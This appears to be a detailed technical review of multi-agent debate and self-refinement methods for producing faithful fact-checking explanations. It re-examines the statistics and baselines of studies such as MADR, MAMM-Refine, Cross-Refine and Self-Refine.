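None of the critics commented on anything the draft left out. Their prompts ask about errors in the explanation and don't mention omissions, so a debater could follow them perfectly and never notice if the draft failed to mention Fritz Edmunds. (The draft may have mentioned him in the part that the paper cuts.)

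### What the annotators found

The main evidence for MADR comes from human annotators, who checked 20 explanations per method for the nine error types. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages and counts.

| Method | Fully faithful | Errors | Errors per explanation | Errors per flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4 of 20 (20%) | 25 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
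| Chain of thought | 1 of 20 (5%) | 42 | 2.10 | 2.2 |
| Self-refinement | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 | 1.60 | 2.0 |
| MADR | 6 of 20 (30%) | 17 | 0.85 | 1.2 |

MADR did best on both measures, and Kim and colleagues write that it "significantly improves" faithfulness, but they report no statistical test. The rise from 20% to 30% is a difference of two explanations. Fisher's exact test gives a p of about 0.72, so a difference at least this large would be common even if the two methods were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for MADR's 30% is about 15% to 52%.

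The methods probably explained the same 20 claims, in which case it makes more sense to compare them claim by claim, but the difference is still not statistically significant. In the most favourable case, MADR kept all four faithful explanations and repaired two others. An exact McNemar test, which considers only the claims on which two methods differ, would then give a p of 0.5. A study would need about 290 explanations per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

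The error counts are stronger evidence. MADR's explanations had 32% fewer errors than zero-shot ones and 47% fewer than self-refined ones. Counting errors also captures improvements that don't change the percentage of faithful explanations. MADR's 14 flawed explanations contained 17 errors in total, so at least 11 had only one error and were a single correction away from passing.

Even so, the error counts provide some evidence that MADR beat self-refinement, but only a hint that it beat zero-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting produced 25 errors and MADR produced 17. If each of these 42 errors were equally likely to come from either method, a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time. For self-refinement's 32 errors and MADR's 17, the figure is about 4%. Errors probably cluster in bad explanations, which makes uneven splits more likely by chance and both results weaker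 than these percentages suggest.

Shorter explanations may also account for part of the fall. The Foxworthy revision dropped two of the four printed statements, and annotators can't mark statements that a refiner has deleted. Kim and colleagues don't report how long the explanations were or how much of the evidence they covered.

The totals also don't show what the debates did to each draft. If MADR started from the drafts that served as the zero-shot baseline, a net fall of eight errors could mean that it removed eight and added none, or that it removed 15 and added seven. The difference matters because a method that removes few errors needs better critics, while one that adds many needs a more reliable refiner or a final check. Annotators could have distinguished these cases by marking the errors in each draft and its revision side by side.

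### Whether precise critiques made the difference

Kim and colleagues attribute MADR's advantage to more precise critiques, and the self-refinement results fit that account. Self-refined explanations were fully faithful no more often than zero-shot ones and had more errors (32 versus 25), as one would expect if the critic kept prompting the reviser to change sound sentences. But a difference that small could easily be due to chance, and nobody graded the critiques. To test the account, annotators would have to mark each objection as valid or not and check whether drafts that received more valid objections improved more. We can judge the objections ourselves only in the Foxworthy debate, where the debaters' critique was not very precise.

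MADR also differs from self-refinement in having two critics, an exchange between them and its own instructions, which include a request to quote the faulty sentence exactly. When the self-refinement prompt asks for errors, it lists eight types and omits overgeneralisation, although the typology earlier in the conversation includes it. Any of these differences could have lowered the error count. Kim and colleagues didn't test two critics without an exchange, or a single critic with the debaters' instructions, so we can't tell whether the debate itself helped.

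They also did not compare MADR with a simpler method that uses as much computation. Almost any method might improve if it could try again several times. The Foxworthy debate took eight calls to a model: one for the draft, two for the first lists, two for the revised lists, two for the judge and one for the refiner. Each further exchange would add three calls. Zero-shot prompting takes one call, and the printed example of self-refinement took three.

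In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) show why such a baseline matters. They gave several methods the same evidence for 300 real-world claims and counted correct verdicts. A single call to a 9-billion-parameter model got 186 right. They then built a "Tribunal", in which two agents propose findings with quotations, a program checks the quotations, and an auditor judges whether they bear on the claim. Using the Tribunal's verdict wherever it reached one, and the single call's verdict otherwise, raised the total to 195.

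Asking the original model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict gave 196 correct verdicts at a similar cost, so the improvement described above may not come from dividing the work among roles. The Tribunal alone did worse than the single call, with 153 to 164 correct verdicts depending on the models in each role, because it abstained on almost half of the claims.

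These results concern verdicts. One can't take a majority vote over paragraphs of explanation, but one can over critiques. The same critic could read the draft five times, and the refiner would receive only the objections raised in at least three of the readings. This would take about as much compute as one of MADR's shorter debates. It would remove objections that the critic raises only occasionally, but not a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

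A different problem is that the annotators marked explanations for the same nine error types listed in the critics' typology, so the prompts for both refinement methods contained the marking scheme. A fair zero-shot baseline would also include the typology, with an instruction to avoid those errors. In the printed prompts for self-refinement and MADR, the typology comes before the draft. If the model wrote its drafts in that conversation, it already had the list of errors in its context, and some of the gain over zero-shot prompting may not come from criticism.

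The automatic scores show a similar pattern. MADR had the highest score only in the two settings in which the judge's prompt also contained the typology. A judge that looks for the typology's nine errors should favor explanations from which debaters have removed anything resembling them. This advantage may be small, since self-refinement also used the typology and did not benefit consistently. Either way, the judge's scores add little to the case for MADR because they barely tracked the human annotations.

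Kim and colleagues ran MADR only on GPT-3.5-Turbo, although they had access to the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. They also didn't test the wording of their prompts, which may matter more for MADR because its several roles require more prompt text than a single zero-shot prompt. They do say that they didn't tune the prompts to favour their method.

A newer model could change the result in either direction. It would be a more accurate critic and a more careful refiner, but its drafts would also contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the objections could be false alarms. In our example of a single critic, about six in seven flags were mistaken when 5% of the sentences were unsupported. If only 1% were unsupported, 97% of the same critic's flags would be mistaken.

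### Later work with newer models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the MADR experiment with a newer model or more human annotation, though later papers cite it. Kong and colleagues describe it as a multi-agent way to align explanations with evidence and warn that interaction between agents can itself introduce hallucinations, but they do not include it in their comparisons. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, by Lo, Shalin and colleagues, also describes MADR without testing it, and measures only how often its own multi-agent method and competing methods reach the right verdict. *Cross-Refine*, by Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024), tested a single separate critic on explanations of health claims, without debate.

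*Program-Guided Refinement with Debate*, by Xue, Liu and colleagues, reuses MADR's design most closely. It keeps the two debaters and their exchange of feedback, and its Debater 2 does work without predefined error types. But the debaters correct a plan for checking a claim, made up of questions to answer and smaller claims to verify, and no one compares the outcome with MADR. The paper measures faithfulness by using the classifier FactCC to compare the plan with the claim, which does not show whether an explanation matches the evidence.

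Their results are mixed even on that measure. With the model Qwen2.5-14B, FactCC accepted 48.7% of the individual steps, up from 18.2% for the older method they built on, but the share of whole plans it accepted fell from 19.1% to 6.6%. The abstract reports gains for both steps and whole plans because it compares the new method on other models with the old one on Qwen2.5-14B.

Better evidence about newer models comes from medicine. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared a single model with three multi-agent arrangements: a panel of specialists, a debate and a two-layer hierarchy. The researchers ran four models on three tasks of 200 items each. An LLM judge split each explanation into separate statements and checked them for hallucinations. On samples that two of the researchers labelled, the judge agreed with them about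 as well as they agreed with each other.

Of the 36 comparisons with a single model, 12 showed a clear difference. Hallucinations fell with debate in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On questions about patients' discharge notes, the task most like explaining a verdict from supplied evidence, an average of 2.8% of the statements in GPT-5.4-mini's explanations were hallucinated with or without debate. The measure for that task counts statements that contradict the notes or each other but not unsupported additions, so it misses part of what we mean by unfaithful. The agents debated their answers, as in the method of Du and colleagues, so the experiment doesn't test debating the critique.

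A second experiment tests the argument for precise critiques more directly. Jang and colleagues took the explanations each model had written alone, showed it the statements the judge had flagged, and asked for a rewrite. This replaces MADR's debaters with a critic of known quality. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its factual contradictions by 53%, from 4.2% of statements to 2.0%, and its contradictions of the supplied source by 22%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed no measurable improvement. It removed most of the logical contradictions it was shown, but introduced new ones at about twice the rate of the other models.

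An accurate critique can help if the reviser can use it. These reductions may be somewhat overstated, because the same judge flagged the errors and graded the rewrites. On the medical exam questions, the models also received the reference that each flagged statement was checked against, whereas MADR's critiques contain only what the debaters have written. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash made fewer factual errors when it saw which statements were wrong, yet on the same exam questions the panel of specialists raised its rate of fabricated statements from 14.7% to 17.4%. The model could repair errors it was shown, but its copies did not reliably find them when they criticised one another.

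## Experiments that add a critic, a second agent or a second model

The MADR experiment can't show whether finding errors or repairing them improved. MADR adds a critique to a single prompt, and it adds a second critic and an exchange between the critics to self-refinement. It doesn't test critics that run on different models, which should be less likely to miss the same errors. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAMM-REFINE*, tested these changes separately and together, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked on summaries and long answers rather than explanations of verdicts, but they also checked whether the source supports each sentence.

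### Three steps and two kinds of debate

The full procedure takes a source and a text about it, and has three steps:

1. Detect: a model reads the source and one sentence of the text, and answers whether the source states or implies the sentence. It gives a reason in at most 50 words.
2. Criticise: for each sentence that failed, a model points to the faulty words, explains the problem and suggests a fix.
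3. Refine: a model edits the text to remove the errors named in the critiques, with as few changes as possible.

One agent can do each step alone, or several can debate it. In a debate, each agent answers, reads all the answers from that round, and answers again. If Aᵢ is agent i and gᵢ(k) is its answer in round k, then

gᵢ(k) = Aᵢ(g₁(k − 1), …, gₙ(k − 1)).

The debate ends when the agents agree, or after ten rounds.

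Agreement is easy to recognise when agents answer yes or no, but two critiques or edited summaries are rarely identical. Wan and colleagues compared two ways of handling this. In "generate", each agent revises its own critique or summary after reading the other's, much as MADR's debaters revise their lists. In "rerank", each agent writes one candidate, and the agents then debate only which candidate has the fewest inconsistencies. They answer with a number, so a program can check whether they agree.

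### Finding the faulty sentences

The tests of the separate steps used TofuEval, a collection of short summaries of interviews (from the MediaSum dataset) and meetings (from MeetingBank). People marked each summary sentence as supported or unsupported and wrote a critique of each unsupported one. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones.

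| Detector | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (small entailment checker) | 72.8 | 69.8 |
| One GPT-4o | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| One Claude | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Two GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Two Claude | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 74.3 | 80.2 |

Two copies of one model did essentially no better than one copy, and did slightly worse on MeetingBank. The pair of different models beat the better of its two members by 1.6 points of balanced accuracy on MediaSum and 2.5 on MeetingBank. We would expect this if copies share their mistakes and different models make different ones, but the differences are small. Each test had about 325 sentences. If 60 of them were unsupported, catching one more would raise balanced accuracy by 0.8 points, so the pair's advantage could be the result of catching just two or three more sentences. Wan and colleagues report no significance test for this step.

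It is also unclear whether discussion produced the advantage. Wan and colleagues report that the two agents (unnamed, but presumably GPT-4o and Claude) agreed on 751 of 813 sentences before any discussion. Their balanced accuracy was 76.2% on those sentences, 52.7% on the 50 they settled after one exchange, and no better than 50% on the 12 that took longer.

When two agents disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so a coin toss would settle their disagreements correctly half the time. The debate did hardly better. The pair can still have higher balanced accuracy than either agent alone if the debate tends to end in "unsupported", because unsupported sentences are rarer and each one caught adds more to the score than a false alarm takes away. But in that case one could skip the debate and flag every sentence that either agent labels "unsupported", a simpler rule that Wan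 and colleagues didn't test.

On MediaSum, pairing GPT-4o with the much weaker Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) gave a score of 71.1, a point below GPT-4o alone. Llama alone scored 62.2. When the two disagreed, Llama switched to GPT-4o's answer about 82% of the time, which was no improvement over using GPT-4o alone. In the other 18%, Llama's arguments led GPT-4o to a wrong answer.

### What a second critic adds

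Models can nearly always identify the error in a sentence once they are told which sentence is faulty. Wan and colleagues gave the critics the sentences that people had marked as unsupported, and had GPT-4o judge whether each critique identified the same error as the human critique. The match rate was 95.1% for a single GPT-4o agent and 98.5% for a single Claude agent. When two agents chose between their critiques, the rate was between 96.8% and 99.2%.

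The rate fell to between 67.1% and 69.5% when the critics had to rely on the mixed pair's detection. The detector had passed about 29% of the faulty sentences, so those sentences never got a useful critique. For the other 71%, the best arrangement matched the human critique about 98% of the time, which a second critic can hardly improve on.

If the detector caught about 71% of unsupported sentences on both datasets, its balanced accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the supported sentences in MediaSum and 10% in MeetingBank. The critique prompt, like MADR's, is written as if there is always an error to describe. The match rates don't cover critiques of these wrongly flagged sentences, because the judge only compared critiques of sentences that people had found faulty.

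The judge's labels are another reason for doubt. On a sample of 50 critiques, two of the researchers agreed with each other fairly well (macro-F1 of 0.80), but the judge agreed with them less well (0.61).

One of these tests comes close to the exchange in MADR. When two GPT-4o critics rewrote their critiques after reading each other's, the match rate was 62.1%, compared with 67.1% for one GPT-4o working alone and 69.5% for two that chose between critiques. More rounds of rewriting made the critiques worse. These results count against the idea that critiques become more precise when critics rewrite them after reading each other's work. They don't prove that MADR's exchange was harmful, because Wan and colleagues averaged the two critics' scores, while MADR's refiner receives both lists and could benefit from an error that appears in only one.

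Combining detection and critique in one step also worked badly. The short reasons detectors gave with their yes-or-no answers matched the human critique in only 52% to 57% of cases, and a separate critique step raised that rate by about 12 percentage points. MADR's debaters also have to do both in one step.

### Rewriting and choosing

The same contrast appears in the refining step, where Wan and colleagues held the critiques from two Claude critics fixed and varied the editor of the summaries. The unedited summaries scored 78.3 on MiniCheck, averaged over all sentences and both datasets.

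| Editor | One agent | Two agents, choosing | Two agents, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Claude | 82.8 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| One of each | 83.7 (average) | 83.4 | 81.4 |

A single GPT-4o given good critiques did nearly as well as any pair of agents. Rewriting after seeing the other agent's version lowered Claude's score by almost four points, and on MeetingBank it left the summaries slightly worse than before any editing (81.6, down from 82.1). Each round of rewriting can introduce new errors, whereas agents that only choose between versions return a text that one of them has already written.

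Choosing between candidates may add little when the agents are copies of one model, because they tend to write nearly the same text. The agents also have to recognise the better text, which Wan and colleagues tested by placing the only faithful summary of a document among several unfaithful ones. In the easiest version on MediaSum, the mixed pair picked the faithful summary 92.3% of the time and a single Claude 84.6%. These percentages look like 12 and 11 out of 13, which is too small a sample to show that either is better. In the hardest version on MeetingBank, the mixed pair was right 62.5% of the time and MiniCheck, a far smaller model, 76.7%.

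### How much of the gain needs several agents

Wan and colleagues' complete method, MAMM-Refine, uses the setup that did best at each step. GPT-4o and Claude debate at the detection step, two Claude agents choose a critique, and two GPT-4o agents choose a revision. The table compares MAMM-Refine with simpler procedures on MediaSum, MeetingBank and UltraChat, a dataset not used to design the method. All scores are from MiniCheck.

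| Procedure | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| One GPT-4o refines, no critique | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| One GPT-4o criticises and refines | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| One GPT-4o detects, criticises and refines | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| One Claude detects and criticises, one GPT-4o refines | 78.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 |
| Two GPT-4o at every step | 79.9 | 87.0 | 79.9 |
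| Full method | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Asking a model to fix a summary without a critique lowered the score on two of the three datasets. On MeetingBank the score fell by more than five points, even though GPT-4o had instructions to copy the summary unchanged if it was already consistent. With a critique, the score rose to three points above the original. On UltraChat the score fell by 1.8 points without a critique and rose by 2.4 with one. The critique helped much less on MediaSum, where refining without one had already raised the score.

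A single GPT-4o agent doing all three steps achieved 60% of the full method's gain on MediaSum (4.8 of 8.0 points), 85% on MeetingBank (4.5 of 5.3) and 74% on UltraChat (2.9 of 3.9). The remaining 0.8 to 3.2 points required more than one agent.

Adding only a second agent or only a second model made little difference. Averaged over the three datasets, a single GPT-4o scored 82.1, two GPT-4o agents at every step scored 82.3, and a single GPT-4o with Claude handling detection and critique scored 82.0. The full method scored 83.8. Wan and colleagues conclude that both multiple agents and multiple models are needed, but their design doesn't quite establish this, because the full method also assigns each step to the combination that had done best at it. When they used the mixed pair at every step instead, the average for MediaSum and MeetingBank was 83.5, compared with 82.9 for the single GPT-4o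 and 84.9 for the full method. So most of the full method's advantage on these two datasets came from matching models to steps. Adding Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to the mixed pair at every step raised the average to 84.2.

Wan and colleagues seem to have picked the best combinations partly from results on the same test documents, which would inflate the full method's scores on MediaSum and MeetingBank. On UltraChat, which doesn't have this problem, the full method scored only 0.2 points higher than a setup in which a single Claude passed its critiques to a single GPT-4o without debate.

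Few of the differences are statistically significant. By MiniCheck, the full method was significantly better (p < 0.05) than the original summaries on MediaSum and MeetingBank, but not on UltraChat. It was also significantly better than the procedures without a critique step on MeetingBank. It was not significantly better than any procedure with a critique, including the single GPT-4o, on any dataset. GPT-4 also scored the summaries from 1 to 5, and by those scores the full method was significantly better than the single GPT-4o only on UltraChat (4.3 against 4.1).

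Wan and colleagues stress that theirs is the only three-step procedure with significant gains over the original on both MediaSum and MeetingBank by both measures. This doesn't by itself establish that it is better than the other three-step procedures, because one procedure can pass the significance threshold against the original while another just misses it, without any reliable difference between the two.

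The scorer is a bigger worry than the sample size. In the detection test, MiniCheck was less accurate on MeetingBank than any of the language models whose work it later scored (69.8%, against 75.5% to 80.2%). Errors at that rate probably don't explain a five-point difference between refining with and without a critique, but they may explain a one-point difference, especially if MiniCheck gives higher scores to some models' wording. People checked only 25 of the final summaries. Their ratings had a Kendall's tau of 0.46 with GPT-4's, far higher than the 0.15 in the MADR experiment, but this doesn't show how well MiniCheck's scores match human ratings.

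The results for long answers look similar. On 100 questions with supporting documents, MiniCheck scores rose from 76.7 for the original answers to 80.1 with one GPT-4o agent and 82.0 with the full method, so the single agent accounted for about 64% of the gain. Using two GPT-4o agents at every step gave a score of 79.1, lower than using one.

Wan and colleagues also tested the procedures without documents, so the agents had no source to check the answers against, and scored truthfulness with a different metric. The full method, which had done best with documents, scored 70.2, the lowest of the four three-step procedures, while the single GPT-4o scored 71.9. Both were still well above the original answers, which scored 62.8.

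### More agents for the same money

Wan and colleagues didn't test a single agent with as much computation as the full method uses. Their pair of GPT-4o agents partly fills this gap, since it roughly doubles the calls to one model, and it brought almost no improvement. But a single agent could use the extra computation better than by debating a copy of itself, for example by reasoning for longer.

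Studies from 2026 control for this more carefully, though on other tasks. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five multi-agent designs, including debate, the same number of reasoning tokens. The questions required facts from several places, as most PolitiHop claims do. Across Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models, the single agent matched or beat the multi-agent designs, except where the model had trouble using its context. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) counts every call to the model and reports that a planner, an executor and a critic together did no better than one agent.

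Whether extra agents help may also depend on the model. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), teams of three agents solved maths problems under the same cap on calls as a single agent. The team beat the single agent with gpt-oss-120b but did significantly worse with gemma-4-31B-it. Maths problems have a definite answer, so neither result applies directly to written explanations.

The clinical study by Jang and colleagues comes closer, because it counted hallucinated statements. Adding more agents changed the hallucination rate by half a percentage point or less on average, and they could rule out no change in only one of 12 comparisons. They then kept the agents' proposals fixed and replaced only the model that reads them and writes the final text. With GPT-5.4-mini in that role, 4.4% of statements contained factual contradictions and 10.6% were fabrications, compared with 4.2% and 11.0%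 when it worked alone, so the weaker agents' proposals made little difference. The rate also stayed close to GPT-5.4-mini's own when it wrote the proposals and a weaker model wrote the final text.

### A separate critic for explanations

Cross-Refine (Wang et al., 2024) tests a separate critic on explanations themselves, including a set from health fact-checking. A generator drafts an explanation using worked examples. A critic decides whether the draft needs work, then writes feedback and its own suggested version. The generator revises its draft using both. The baseline was self-refinement, which has no suggested version.

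Wang and colleagues tested all nine pairings of three open-weight models that are now old, Qwen2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B, including each model paired with itself. One of their measures, TIGERScore, uses a model trained to list the mistakes in a text and deduct points for each. All nine pairings lost fewer points than self-refinement on commonsense questions, and at least eight did on sentence pairs where the model had to explain a logical relation.

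The results were different for the health claims. When acting as their own critic in the Cross-Refine procedure, all three models did better than with self-refinement on TIGERScore and on two measures of similarity to the human-written explanation. But four or five of the six mixed pairs did worse on all three measures. (The exact number is unclear because the column headings in the paper's tables are inconsistent about which model was the generator.) Qwen2 as its own critic lost 0.79 TIGERScore points per explanation, while most of the mixed pairs lost between 2.6 and 2.9.

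Wang and colleagues suggest that models without medical knowledge give one another bad feedback. This can't be the whole reason, because the same models produced useful feedback on their own drafts for the same claims, and the prompt included the relevant sentences of evidence. In their measurements on the health claims, the final explanations from four of the six mixed pairs had a similarity of only 0.39 to 0.51 to both the draft and the critic's suggestion, compared with 0.90 and 0.96 when Qwen2 was its own critic. The mixed pairs apparently wrote something new more than they copied bad suggestions. Claude showed the same weakness when it rewrote its summaries in the experiment by Wan and colleagues.

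Mixing models helped with detection in one study but hurt results in the other. Differences in skill may partly explain this. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally good detectors, whereas the models in Cross-Refine ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Llama's effect on GPT-4o shows that an unequal partner can affect results. The tasks also differed. GPT-4o and Claude had to settle on a yes or no answer, while the Cross-Refine generator had to write a new paragraph using another model's advice.

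The benefit of Cross-Refine can't depend on having a second model, because a model acting as its own critic beat self-refinement. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the suggested explanation, but their test of this is unconvincing. They removed either the feedback or the suggestion for Qwen2 on the sentence pairs. TIGERScore got worse both times, as they expected. But without the suggestion, both similarity measures improved, and they misread one of these improvements as a sharp decline.

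Human annotators also rated explanations of ten items from each of two datasets, with two annotators per explanation, and said whether they saw any hallucination or misinformation. On the health claims, every case in which a model was its own critic got a perfect score of 1.00. Self-refinement got 0.75 with Qwen2 and 1.00 with Llama3, and three of the four mixed pairs got 0.50 or less.

This agrees with the automatic scores but is weak evidence. The annotators had no medical training, and agreement between them was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The faithfulness scores are also all multiples of 0.25. An average of 20 yes-or-no ratings could take many other values, so the scores may be based on fewer ratings than the design suggests.

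### Fact-checkers made of several agents

Many developers of recent fact-checking programs divide the work among agents and promise better explanations, but few have had anyone evaluate the explanations. The best evaluation is in *RW-Post*, which introduces a dataset of social media posts and a program called AgentFact. AgentFact's five agents plan the check, search for text, search for and analyse images, reason about the evidence, and write the explanation. If the reasoning agent reports low confidence, the program plans and searches again.

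Three annotators rated the output of AgentFact and of LEMMA, an older program, on a scale from 0 (a severe problem) to 1 (no problem). The same annotators gave near-perfect scores to the reference explanations for 40 posts.

| What the annotators rated | LEMMA | AgentFact | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the reasoning | 0.445 | 0.767 | 0.969 |
| Explanation uses its evidence accurately | 0.796 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
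| Explanation justifies the verdict | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.937 |

AgentFact's advantage over LEMMA is large and significant on all three measures, but it still falls well short of the reference on reasoning. Annotators scored a problem 1 if absent, 0.5 if mild and 0 if severe, so an average of 0.767 means they found no unsupported reasoning in somewhere between 53% and 77% of their ratings.

We can't attribute this advantage to the division into agents. AgentFact and LEMMA both ran on GPT-4o-mini with the same search engine, which is a good control, but AgentFact also rates the reliability of its sources, runs reverse image searches and has to cite its evidence by number. It also reached the right verdict more often (57.8% against 42.1% on the full test set), and wrong verdicts tend to come with bad explanations. The researchers removed agents one at a time, but measured only the effect on verdicts.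 Removing the text search lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 37.3% in the version they used for this test. Removing the planner, the image agent or the intermediate reasoning lowered it by about three to four points each.

The evidence mattered more than any of these agents. GPT-4o-mini got 84.5% of the verdicts right when given the dataset's evidence, with no search or other agents.

AgentFact could reach a correct verdict on very little evidence. One post claimed that a photograph showed 26 corrupt Chinese politicians shortly before their execution. AgentFact correctly called this false and declared the picture "100% miscaptioned", but its main evidence was a Getty Images search page titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos". The reference explanation identifies the scene as a 2004 sentencing rally in Wenzhou and the people on display as convicted criminals. The instructions for AgentFact's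 reasoning agent also allow it to go beyond the search results and add evidence from its own knowledge, with a source and a link.

*Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) evaluates the explanations of another multi-agent program, but not for faithfulness to the evidence. GPT-4 ranked explanations from four methods for coverage, logical soundness and readability. Its prompt contained the claim and the four explanations with their verdicts, but no evidence, so a fluent but fabricated explanation could have ranked first on all three criteria.

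Xue and colleagues also did not evaluate explanations against evidence for their program PGR-Debate, whose debaters are modelled on MADR's. Debate did not consistently improve verdicts. With Qwen2.5-32B and the correct evidence supplied, it raised the F1 score from 68.5 to 71.5 on claims that need two pieces of evidence, but lowered it from 65.8 to 63.6 on claims that need three. Removing the agent that merges the debaters' feedback raised the reported "error rate" from 2.6% to 15.6%. This rate counts claims for which the program returned an error instead of a verdict, so it measures whether the plans run, not whether an explanation is accurate.

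In *TRUST Agents*, Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues (2026) evaluated only their system's verdicts. One agent writes a report with numbered citations, and a larger version of the system adds a jury of four verifiers with different personas, such as a "Strict Legalist" and a "Causal Skeptic". They claim substantial gains in interpretability over simpler methods, but nobody rated the reports or checked the citations.

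The larger version, which included the jury, answered "uncertain" for about 82% of claims, compared with 70% for the version without it. Both versions had an accuracy of 52% when "uncertain" was counted as "true", which was the more favourable choice. A single call to GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had an accuracy of 58% without reading any evidence.

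## Refinement guided by word importance, mechanical checks or internal activations

The experiments described so far mostly changed who criticises the explanation, but it is also possible to change what the critic knows. A critique that a model writes from the original prompt uses only information that was already available for the first draft. A list of the words that influenced the model's answer, or an error message from a program that compared each number with the evidence, gives the reviser new information. If the source of the feedback matters more than the number of agents, a single model with good feedback should improve more than a model that only gets extra attempts or critics.

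### Self-correction with and without outside information

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the loop that later methods adapted. One model M writes a draft y₀ for an input x, then alternates between feedback and rewriting:

fbₜ = M(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

The model receives all its earlier drafts and feedback, and the loop runs for at most four rounds. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to give feedback that names a specific phrase and proposes a specific change. Specific feedback mattered a lot in some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. When it sped up programs, the scores were much closer (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8).

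The gains were largest where quality was a matter of preference. GPT-4's score for replies in a conversation rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but its score on maths problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. ChatGPT's feedback said that everything looked good on 94% of the maths problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, its maths score rose by more than five points.

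Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined this difference in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to review their answers and try again, first with the correct labels used to stop the loop once an answer was right, and then without outside information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

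| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column overstates what the models learned from the labels, because a right answer could never change to a wrong one. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so if GPT-3.5's second and third attempts had been random guesses among the options it hadn't tried, half of its wrong answers would have become right. Its score would then have been 87.9%, only slightly below its actual score.

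Two other results from Huang and colleagues are relevant to testing refinement methods. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds got 83.0% right, but a majority vote over nine independent answers, the same number the debate generated, got 88.2%. They then revisited a task from *Self-Refine* in which the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. Refinement had raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%, but the first prompt hadn't clearly said that every word must appear. With that instruction added, a single call covered 81.8%, and refinement then lowered coverage to 75.1%. MADR's comparison with zero-shot prompting has the same weakness, because only the refinement prompts contained the list of error types.

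Later results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that 11 correction methods improved accuracy overall on commonsense, maths and programming tasks, especially on complex reasoning. *RefineBench* (2025), which grades answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields against checklists, found that most models improved little over five turns of self-refinement but improved a lot when they received feedback. Without feedback, even reasoning models struggled because they kept fixing only the aspects they had addressed at the start.

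Good feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision, though. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models mechanical tasks, such as writing a text of an exact length that keeps certain phrases. After each draft, a program correctly reported every remaining violation. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in only 17.4%. Size did not reliably predict success, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 75.8% and Qwen3 with 32 billion only 56.0%.

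When different models revised the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B still beat the three small models it was compared with by 42 to 77 percentage points, so these gaps don't just reflect better first drafts. Failing models often resubmitted an earlier text. The clinical study by Jang and colleagues found a similar divide between GPT-5.4-mini and a much smaller Llama model. For the best current models, the main limit is therefore probably the feedback, at least when someone can state the error as precisely as a word count. It is much harder to be that precise about whether S supports a sentence.

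### Important words as feedback

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) used the loop to try to make explanations more faithful to the model's reasoning. In their method, SR-NLE, a model answers a question, explains the answer in about two short sentences, then refines the explanation over three rounds while the answer stays fixed.

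They compared two kinds of feedback. One is a free-text critique in which the model says whether the explanation reflects its actual reasoning and what is missing. The other is a list of the five words in the question that mattered most to the answer, with an instruction to work them into the explanation. They chose the words in three ways:

- The model ranks the words itself.
- Attention weights, which govern how much a model draws on each earlier token (a word or part of one), show where the model was "looking" as it wrote the answer.
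- Integrated gradients measure how strongly the answer responds to each token as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text.

For attention and integrated gradients, a word's score is the total influence of its tokens on the answer:

score(w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ|,

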